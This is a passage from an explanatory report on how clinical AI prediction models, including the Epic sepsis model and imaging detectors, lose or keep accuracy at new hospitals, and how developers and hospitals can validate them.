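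Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, found an average AUC of 0.86 across 451 studies (prediction interval 0.68 to 0.94) and the same average in the 241 that had external or temporal validation. This, too, compares groups of studies rather than two scores for the same model.

### Models already in use

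Most of these reviews cover research models, but Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, looked for models that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. They used language models to screen the literature up to January 2024, checked the results by hand, and kept 171 studies with 209,772 patients. When the patients came from the same country or city as the model, the models' accuracy averaged 82.9%, against 77.3% for the doctors in the same studies. When the patients came from elsewhere, the models averaged 74.1% and the doctors 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

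The models' accuracy was nearly nine points lower in new places, while the doctors' was only one point lower. This suggests that the cases there were not much harder, at least for people. But the two groups of studies covered different models and diseases, so the nine points are not the average drop in accuracy when a hospital adopts a model from abroad. The 82.9% is also not an internal score in the usual sense, because a test at another hospital in the same country could count as the same place. The reviewers excluded 339 other studies that didn't report enough about the patients or the results.

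### How many models never have an external test

These comparisons leave out most published models, because their developers tested them only on data from the original source or did not validate them at all. Ghimire and colleagues found that, of 1,063 neurosurgery studies, 479 had only internal validation and 140 had none. Only two set out purely to validate an existing model, so independent teams seem to rarely check each other's work.

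Wurm, Ertel and Laue (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in orthopedic trauma surgery*, report an even higher share for models of fractures and other injuries, although a single reviewer did the screening. Two other recent reviews found the same pattern: *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, on intensive care patients with sepsis, and *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, on a heart valve procedure.

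| Field | Studies | Without an external test |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology, 2015–2019 | 535 | 366 (68%) |
| Neurosurgery | 1,063 | 619 (58%) |
| Orthopaedic trauma | 146 | 124 (85%) |
| Sepsis outcomes in intensive care | 75 | 48 (64%) |
| Outcomes after valve replacement | 67 | 49 (73%) |

The reviews define an external test differently. The neurosurgery and heart valve reviews count a test on later patients from the same hospital as external, so those rows probably understate the share of models never tested at a new hospital. Prospective evidence is even rarer. Only 51 of the neurosurgery studies (4.8%) combined prospective data with external or temporal validation, and the reviewers found two prospective studies in orthopaedic trauma and three for sepsis.

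### A model that kept its score

Performance often drops at new hospitals, but not always. In *Screening and diagnosis of cardiovascular disease using artificial intelligence-enabled cardiac magnetic resonance*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained two models on heart MRI scans from 7,900 people at Fuwai Hospital in Beijing. The first model detects abnormal hearts, and the second distinguishes between 11 diseases. They then tested both on 1,819 people from seven other medical centres in China.

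| | Fuwai Hospital (cross-validation) | Seven other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, AUC | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| Screening, F1 score | 0.977 | 0.970 |
| Diagnosis, AUC | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Diagnosis, F1 score | 0.906 | 0.884 |

The large number of patients makes these results much more reliable than those from the small external tests above. Many of the diseases also cause changes in the heart's shape that are easy to see on a scan, such as a thickened wall or an enlarged chamber. This fits the finding from tissue slides that models hold up best when the outcome is clearly visible in the image.

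However, the test was easier than real screening in some ways. In both datasets, the healthy people were younger than the patients and more often women. An external test can't reveal that a model relies on a clue that works in both datasets, as DeGrave and colleagues found with COVID-19. But age and sex could account for only a small part of an AUC of 0.99.

The external group also had 1,416 people with heart disease out of 1,819, a far higher proportion than a screening programme would have. At a specificity of 90%, the screening model found 95.9% of them, which gives a PPV of about 97%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be about 34% if only 5% of the people screened had heart disease.

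### Are the average drops too small?

Publication bias probably makes the reviews too optimistic. A team whose model fails at a second hospital may fix the model, pick another hospital or never publish, and nobody knows how many of these failures are missing from the reviews. Kelly, Judge and colleagues suspect publication bias in their sample, because so many of the published scores were high in both internal and external tests.

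Developers also tend to use whichever external data they can get. In the RAISE review, 60 of the 169 papers with external validation used public datasets, and the sepsis studies often trained on one public American intensive care database and tested on another. Public data may be easier than the cases seen in routine care. Yu and colleagues traced the largest gain in their review to a public set of breast ultrasound images, which its own researchers described as containing very straightforward examples. Yu and colleagues also warn that shortcuts in the images can raise an external score.

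Some biases work the other way. As earlier examples showed, a score can also fall because the new hospital labels the disease differently or its patients are more alike.

A model with a high AUC may still fail in the ways that matter most to a hospital. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance* covers 91 studies of models that monitor patients and warn of sepsis. The median AUC was 0.886 when researchers tested the models six hours before sepsis began, and 0.783 when they tested them on patients from other hospitals over the whole hospital stay. Because the time window also changed, the drop isn't purely due to the change of hospital.

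The reviewers also used the Utility Score, which rewards timely alerts and penalises late, missed and false ones. A system that never raises an alert scores 0. The median was 0.381 in internal validation and −0.164 in external validation, so the typical model was worse than having no alerts at a new site, although an AUC of 0.783 looks respectable. Only 54.9% of the studies tested models over the whole stay and reported both kinds of measure.

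Many studies don't report calibration, which limits what reviews can compare. Only 23 of the 67 heart valve studies reported calibration or a related measure. In *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, 2 of 13 studies described it. One model's AUC fell from 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.81 at five outside sites, but it was well calibrated at all of them. By contrast, a model for melanoma of the eye in *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* had an AUC of 0.849 internally and 0.861 externally, but its predicted risks were less accurate on the outside patients.

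### From an average to one model

Suppose a hospital is considering a radiology model and knows only that its held-out AUC is 0.92. The figures from Yu and colleagues suggest roughly a one in two chance that the AUC will stay above 0.87, and a one in four chance that it will be 0.82 or lower. This is a reason not to accept the held-out score as it stands, but the odds come from older models whose developers published an external test. The hospital's model may be newer and have no published external test.

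The average drop is also small compared with the differences between models. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists an MRI model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% on outside data, and another model whose balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages that were not in its training data. A single model's results can also vary widely from one new hospital to the next. A kidney injury model had an AUC of 0.720 internally, 0.577 in one external test and 0.798 in another. The average external AUC, 0.69, is close to the internal one but differs from each external result by about 0.11.

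An average also doesn't show why a score fell. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), researchers developed a model at four hospitals and tested it at a fifth, where its score was lower. They then selected patients from the fifth hospital who resembled the original patients in the measurements the model uses, but the score was still lower. They suspect that the same measurements correspond to a different risk at that hospital.

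## What happened to AI tools in use in hospitals

Most of the models in these reviews were research models that teams had tested on archived cases. Some hospitals have also checked tools that were already scoring their own patients. One of the most closely studied is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it plays a part in about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. The model runs inside Epic Systems' patient-record software, which serves 54% of American patients, according to a statement by Epic's CEO reported in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

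### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from the patient's record. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff if the score reaches the hospital's threshold. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

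In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where its AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the PPV as 12%, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. The alerts caught only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the patients an early warning could help most.

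Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nine of the 11 sites were in the largest study, and the other two studies took place at Michigan over overlapping dates, so the average is less informative than the range. Across the nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis is probably harder to pick out when many patients are already very sick.

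Patel and colleagues also compared Epic's figures with independent ones for its other tools:

| Tool | Epic's AUC | AUC in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

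Epic's figures for deterioration and death in intensive care were close to what other researchers found. The gap for end-of-life care is partly due to case mix, since two of the three studies included only cancer patients, whose risks vary less. But the third study covered 215,731 older adults, and the AUC was still only 0.82.

### Why Epic and Michigan got different scores

Singh gave two reasons for the gap between Epic's sepsis results and the Michigan team's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which doctors and hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies. Singh said Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but that its analysis wasn't wrong. A separate study that also used billing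 codes found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, which supports this explanation.

Another suspected cause is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, so the orders improve the score, but a doctor who orders them already suspects an infection. Similarly, the chest tubes reveal a collapsed lung only after treatment.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the timing of predictions mattered. They evaluated the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time counting only the predictions made before a certain point. For each stay, they used the model's highest score up to that point.

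| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model therefore did no better than guessing at the stage when a warning would have told doctors something new.

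The model's reliance on doctors' orders probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because any model has less information earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this rough comparison, a bit more than half of Epic's drop would have happened even without the reliance on orders.

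The alerts had similar timing problems at two emergency departments in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits in 2023, while the alerts were live. Only 550 of the 5,433 sepsis cases (10%) had an alert in the six hours before onset. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

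### Version 2

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. The model now uses the international Sepsis-3 definition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time doctors suspect an infection. Researchers usually infer that suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Version 2 combines many decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients before switching it on.

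In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits and admissions, at four American health systems that had each tuned it locally. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
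|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 to the researchers, so this time its figure was a fair guide to how well the model would rank patients. The thresholds, however, did not transfer between hospitals. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, but it would catch fewer at Michigan, where catching 60% requires a threshold of 14. PPV also varied twofold. Prevalence explains only part of this, since MetroHealth had the least sepsis but a higher PPV than Michigan.

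The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Version 2 was better than version 1, which the hospitals kept running silently. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Comparing version 2 with the AUC of 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the new study included many emergency patients who went home within hours and were easy to rank below patients with sepsis.

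*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The locally trained version 2 of the model had an AUC of 0.89 across all encounters, two thirds of which were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, its AUC was 0.75.

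Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. The model and patients were the same each time, so the 0.09 difference between the highest and lowest AUC came entirely from the labels.

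Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC fell little or not at all when they used only scores from before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but under the Sepsis-3 definition it fell to 0.75 with scores from before the first lactate order.

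It isn't clear how much local tuning contributed. Wong and colleagues couldn't test an untuned version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues silently ran an untuned version at three Boston-area hospitals and found an AUC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned versions (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

### One score per stay or one per prediction

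The version 2 figures above, including the 0.86, treat each hospital stay as one case. Tuttle and colleagues then scored the same model on the same patients by whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and the PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, which raised the number of false alerts for every true one from about 6 to about 24.

A hypothetical hospital shows how this happens. Out of 1,000 stays, 30 involve sepsis, and the model alerts at some point in 18 of these and in 100 of the others. Scored per stay, the PPV is 18 / 118, or 15%. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Suppose that the 18 patients have high scores for the ten hours before sepsis, and that a high score counts as correct only if sepsis follows within four hours. Each of these patients then has 16 correct high scores and 24 incorrect ones. If the other 100 patients have high scores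 for 20 hours each, they add 8,000 incorrect ones. The PPV per prediction is

(18 × 16) / (18 × 40 + 8,000) = 288 / 8,720 ≈ 3%

The AUC falls for other reasons. In their per-stay analysis, Tuttle and colleagues used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms didn't count. For everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay, but the typical stay without sepsis lasted under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. They also chose which scores to use based on when sepsis occurred, which nobody on the ward can know in advance.

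The per-prediction analysis compared patients at the same hour of their stay. By the second day, most people with minor complaints have gone home, and the remaining patients are sicker and harder to tell apart, which may explain the large drop. Dutta and colleagues also used an eight-hour window, but they appear to have pooled predictions from all hours, and their AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.84.

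The right method depends on how the hospital uses the score. The per-stay figure is closer to what staff experience if they add a patient to a watch list once, while the per-prediction figure is closer if an alert interrupts a nurse each time. Hospitals usually silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

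### Brain scans and lung scans

Detecting brain bleeds on CT scans is one of the most established uses of medical AI. *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* describes a research model for this task that was 99.4% accurate on validation scans. The developers then connected the model to the image archive of a hospital that had supplied no training data. It was 96.0% accurate on 452 scans there, so its error rate rose from 0.6% to 4.0%.

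*Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI* (Willemink) summarises two studies of commercial detectors from a single vendor. In one, Chavoshi and colleagues (2025) tested a bleed detector on 101,944 head scans from 17 hospitals in one American health system. Specificity was 97.6%, but the software was much less sensitive to small, older or single-location bleeds, and its sensitivity among outpatients was only 72.2%. Large, fresh bleeds are easier for radiologists too, so the software was weakest on the bleeds where radiologists most need help. Willemink suspects that the vendor trained it mainly on emergency scans, but the vendor hasn't published its training data.

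Savage and colleagues (2024) studied 9,954 scans at one centre. Radiologists were correct 99.2% of the time with bleed-detection software and 99.5% without it. Scans with bleeding took about as long to report with the software (150 minutes) as without it (147 minutes). An accurate detector can therefore add nothing if radiologists rarely miss a bleed.

Hospitals can sometimes look for a model's weaknesses before they affect patients. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) proposes taking scans with known answers, altering them to imitate different scanner settings, and rerunning the model. Soliman tried this with a public lung-nodule detector on 21 CT scans containing 126 nodules. The detector found 45% of the nodules in the original scans and 41% to 42% when Soliman added noise to imitate a lower radiation dose. When Soliman blurred the scans to imitate slices 5 mm thick, the detector found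 only 26%.

The drop with thicker slices is large enough to be worth checking elsewhere, but the 45% is hard to interpret. The scans come from the same public collection as the detector's training data, so this wasn't an external test, and a detector should do well on them. The low starting score may be due to a problem with the set-up.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Archives can also leave out the images that cause the most trouble. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examines a Google system at 11 Thai clinics, where nurses photograph patients' eyes to check for retinal damage caused by diabetes. Patients had often waited weeks for a specialist to read the photographs, and the system was meant to give a result within minutes.

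In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images for low quality. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they considered readable. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a day off work. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads. Testing the system's accuracy on readable images could not have revealed these problems.

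The system remained accurate in a later study of patients at nine Thai clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reported a sensitivity of 91% for sight-threatening disease, against 85% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images. Specificity was about 95% for both. However, hospitals still received many referrals. The clinics referred 31.5% of the 7,651 patients, some of them only because their images were unreadable or their eyesight was poor.

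### A delirium model at a second hospital

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that can affect up to a third of hospital patients, and staff often miss it. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built a model that estimates the risk from patients' records, including the text of clinical notes. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a second hospital in the same health system, Mount Sinai Morningside, ran the model live without retraining. The AUC was 0.91 there and 0.94 at the first hospital, although the patients differed in age, ethnicity and rates of dementia.

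After the model went live at the second hospital, the monthly rate of detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. But about three in four flagged patients did not have delirium, and the study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications. The two hospitals belong to the same organisation, so the result is weaker evidence about hospitals with different records and habits.

*Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* reports an AUC of 0.82 on past patients at the first hospital and 0.94 in live use there, for what appears to be the same model. Scores usually fall when a model moves from past data to live use. The live patients may have been easier to rank by risk, but the way the hospital identified delirium cases could also have raised the score.

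### Missing labels

Mount Sinai's *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction* (2025) explains that the model alerts a specially trained team, which assesses the patient. Flagged patients are therefore more likely to get a diagnosis than others with the same symptoms.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have delirium, and the model flags 200 patients, 80 of whom have it. Its true sensitivity is 40%. The team that assesses flagged patients finds all 80 cases, while ward staff notice only 20 of the 120 cases among unflagged patients. The hospital's records then contain 100 cases, 80 of which the model flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 80%.

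The sensitivity, specificity and PPV from live use at the first hospital imply that only about 3% of admissions had recorded delirium, far below the one in three that Mount Sinai gives as the upper limit, so many cases may never have received a label.

The labels used to test AI tools for sepsis and brain bleeds can miss cases that doctors missed. Under Sepsis-3, a patient whose doctors never suspected an infection has no culture or antibiotic order and so counts as not having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not include such cases. Chavoshi and colleagues took their labels from radiologists' reports, so a scan would usually count as normal if the radiologist missed the bleed.

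### When the alert changes the outcome

A doctor's response to an alert can affect whether the alert is counted as correct. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert is counted as correct. Successful treatment can also make a correct alert look like a false alarm. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent it in 10 of them. The PPV calculated from the records is then 20% instead of 30%.

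Wong and colleagues argue that these effects were small in their study. The rate of sepsis didn't change after version 2 went live, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. But the rate could also have stayed stable because two effects cancelled out. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by running their models silently, but this works only before staff start to see the alerts. Wong and colleagues couldn't do this because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

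A silent test also can't show whether the alerts help anyone. After Kamran and colleagues' study, Epic pointed to other research in which its model cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. Dutta and colleagues note that this research compared patients before and after the alerts began and used billing codes to identify sepsis. If 20 of 100 patients with a sepsis code die in the first period, the death rate is 20%. If the alerts then lead doctors to code 50 more mild cases, all of whom would have survived without the alerts, the rate falls to 13% even though the alerts saved no one. Randomly assigning which patients' doctors see the alerts, and counting deaths among all patients, would avoid this error.

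## Site-wise splits, external validation and repeated local validation

Even without a trial, developers and hospitals can learn much more about a model than from a held-out score alone. The methods differ mainly in the data they need. Some use only the developers' archive, while others need images or confirmed diagnoses from the hospital that will use the model.

### Holding out one hospital at a time

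If a dataset comes from several hospitals, developers can check how well their method works at a hospital that supplied no training data. Leave-one-site-out validation does this as follows:

1. Set aside all the patients from one hospital.
2. Train the model on the other hospitals' patients. This includes every step that learns from data, such as rescaling, choosing settings and picking a threshold.
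3. Test the finished model once on the hospital set aside.
4. Repeat until each hospital has been the test set, and report each result separately.

Preserved-site cross-validation, which Howard and colleagues used on tissue slides, follows the same idea but holds out several hospitals at once.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Developers should compare settings using only the training hospitals, and should keep all of a hospital's data on the same side of each inner split. Otherwise they may favour settings that help the model exploit a hospital's marks.

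Baygin and colleagues illustrate the method with an example in which they chose the numbers of right and wrong answers themselves. Three centres each contribute 200 examinations, half of them positive.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation, centres mixed | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Centre 1 held out | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Centre 2 held out | 78% | 82% | 80% |
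| Centre 3 held out | 57% | 65% | 61% |

At centre 3 the model misses 43 of the 100 sick patients, and its accuracy is only 11 points better than guessing. The 93% is still a fair estimate for new patients at the same three centres.

Results from three centres are weak evidence of how a model will perform at a fourth. The average accuracy with each centre held out is 76.7%. A confidence interval that treats the 600 examinations as independent runs from 73% to 80%, but this is too narrow for a claim about new centres because the developers have tested only three. The standard interval based on the three centres' results (89%, 80% and 61%) runs from 41% to 112%, which is too wide to be useful. Adding more images from the same centres wouldn't help. Baygin and colleagues recommend showing the result for each centre, along with details of its equipment and patients, so that readers can look for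 the reason centre 3 did badly.

Leave-one-site-out validation also tests a method of building models rather than the model a hospital will install. In this example, the developers would train three models, each on two centres, and then usually train a final one on all three. The final model may do somewhat better at a new hospital than those three because it was trained on more varied data, but nobody has tested it at one.

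### Estimating the drop from the original data alone

Developers with data from only one hospital can't hold out a separate hospital for testing. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024), Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues proposed a way to estimate a model's score on external data from the original dataset. They train a network normally and record its held-out AUC. Then they scramble every image by moving each pixel to a random place, and train and test the same type of network on the scrambled images.

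No doctor could diagnose anything from a scrambled X-ray. Only the overall mix of dark and bright pixels survives, and that mix depends partly on the scanner and its settings. If the second network still beats guessing, the researchers assume it is using clues that won't carry over to other hospitals, and they subtract its advantage:

estimated external AUC = held-out AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5

For a network trained on the Boston X-rays, this gives 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, or 0.73 before rounding. The network's actual AUC on the Stanford X-rays was 0.73. The researchers applied the method to X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings (ECGs), lung sounds and written discharge notes, scrambling time points or words and letters where there were no pixels. These are some of the results:

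| Training data | Held-out AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung disease on CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

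On average, the held-out AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The 0.04 slightly understates the estimate's typical error because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Ignoring direction, the typical error was about 0.05, still far smaller than 0.20. For the Stanford X-rays, however, the held-out AUC was closer to the truth than the estimate.

The method's estimate is too low when the disease itself changes the overall brightness or signal level, because the method then subtracts real evidence along with the shortcuts. This may explain why the estimate for the ECGs was 0.18 too low. The network trained on scrambled ECGs had an AUC of 0.60 on scrambled ECGs from another hospital, so some of what it learned carried over. The estimate is too high when a shortcut depends on shape or position and leaves the mix of pixels unchanged, because scrambling destroys the shortcut,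 so the method can't subtract it.

The formula also gives the same estimate for every hospital. The Boston network's actual AUC was 0.73 at Stanford and 0.76 on the NIH images, and it could be much lower at a hospital with unusual equipment. A high scrambled score is therefore a good reason to distrust a held-out result, but a low one doesn't show that a model will work at a particular hospital.

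### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

A hospital can often run a model on its own recent images long before anyone has time to label them. If the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated, the hospital could estimate the model's accuracy without labels. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% would be right, so the average confidence over all the images would equal the accuracy.

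Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their confidence needs correcting first, usually by temperature scaling. Developers divide the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They choose the constant that makes average confidence equal accuracy on labelled tuning cases from the original hospital, then apply the same correction to the new hospital's unlabelled images.

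Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, extended this approach in a tool called MOVAL. It corrects the network's confidence separately for each diagnosis, because a network trained on few examples of a rare disease tends to be too sure of common diagnoses and not sure enough of the rare one. It also averages several measures of confidence. The researchers tested it on two collections of everyday photographs, which they distorted artificially, and on photographs of skin lesions. For the skin lesions, they trained on one public collection and tested on seven others from different institutions.

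The average error across the three tasks was 3.1 percentage points for accuracy, 8.1 for AUC, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for PPV. An estimated accuracy of 85% is therefore quite informative, but if the estimated PPV is 60%, the actual PPV could easily be 40% or 80%.

A hypothetical example shows why sensitivity is much harder to estimate than accuracy. A model runs on 1,000 unlabelled images. It flags 200, with an average predicted risk of 75%, and clears the other 800, with an average predicted risk of 5%. If those predictions are right, 150 of the flagged patients and 40 of the cleared ones are sick, so the accuracy is 91% and the sensitivity is 150 / 190, or 79%. If the true risk among the cleared patients is 10%, the model has missed 80 sick patients. The accuracy then falls to 87%, and the sensitivity falls to 65%.

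These estimates assume that the link between confidence and correctness is the same at the new hospital. Li and colleagues designed their tool for changes in scanners and imaging protocols, and they warn against relying on it if the new hospital labels the disease differently or treats a different population. They also acknowledge that estimating accuracy from unlabelled images always requires assumptions of this kind. The term λ in the domain-adaptation bound poses the same problem, because a hospital can't measure it without diagnoses.

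The assumption can fail badly. In Sharma and Tapadiva's white blood cell experiment, the gap between confidence and accuracy was still 0.32 after recalibration on the original images. If most of that gap was overconfidence, accuracy estimated from average confidence would have been about 30 percentage points too high. Li and colleagues advise checking a small labelled sample whenever the change might be severe, but a hospital often can't tell how severe it is until it has the labels.

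### The dispute over external validation

An external test uses confirmed diagnoses from the new place, so it needs no assumptions about brightness or confidence. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool used outside the setting where it was developed. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, argue that researchers should also measure how much the external data differ from the training data. A good score is stronger evidence when the external patients are very different from those in the training data.

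Marconi and Cabitza mainly complain that researchers do too little external validation. They searched nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 and found that only 3.7% of machine-learning articles mentioned it. In the reviews described earlier, 15% to 42% of studies had an external test. Those reviews covered only studies of clinical models, whereas Marconi and Cabitza counted every article with "machine learning" or "deep learning" in its title, abstract or keywords, so their figure probably exaggerates the problem. Interest is also growing, since 232 of the 239 articles that mentioned external validation came from the last five years.

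In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that every hospital validate a model locally before using it and repeatedly afterwards. They argue that developers choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where the model will be sold. Many models also rely on how a hospital works, such as when its doctors order tests. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because care and record-keeping differ so much there.

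Youssef and colleagues would require a pilot phase even when a hospital without suitable data adopts a model that did well on similar patients elsewhere. They point out in *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of their article, that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines.

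Van Calster and colleagues object to calling any model "validated", because an external test is a snapshot of one place at one time. One of their examples is a model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. Deaths in a new group could range from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted.

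Van Calster and colleagues want more external tests, preferably in many places, so that researchers can measure how much a model's performance varies from place to place. They also recommend a local study before any hospital uses a model. They criticise journals that require an external validation with every new model, because researchers may report just one favourable result.

The case against relying on one external test is strong, but the case for replacing external tests altogether is weaker. A hospital choosing between ten products can't test all of them on its own patients, so it needs outside results to narrow the list. Once a hospital publishes its local results, they also become external evidence for other hospitals. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, and those results together are more useful to a tenth hospital than any one of them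 alone.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the sensible middle position that tests should match the intended use. A hospital that builds a model only for itself mainly needs to test it on its own later patients. Tests at other hospitals become important if the developers want the model to be used there.

### Different patients or a worse model

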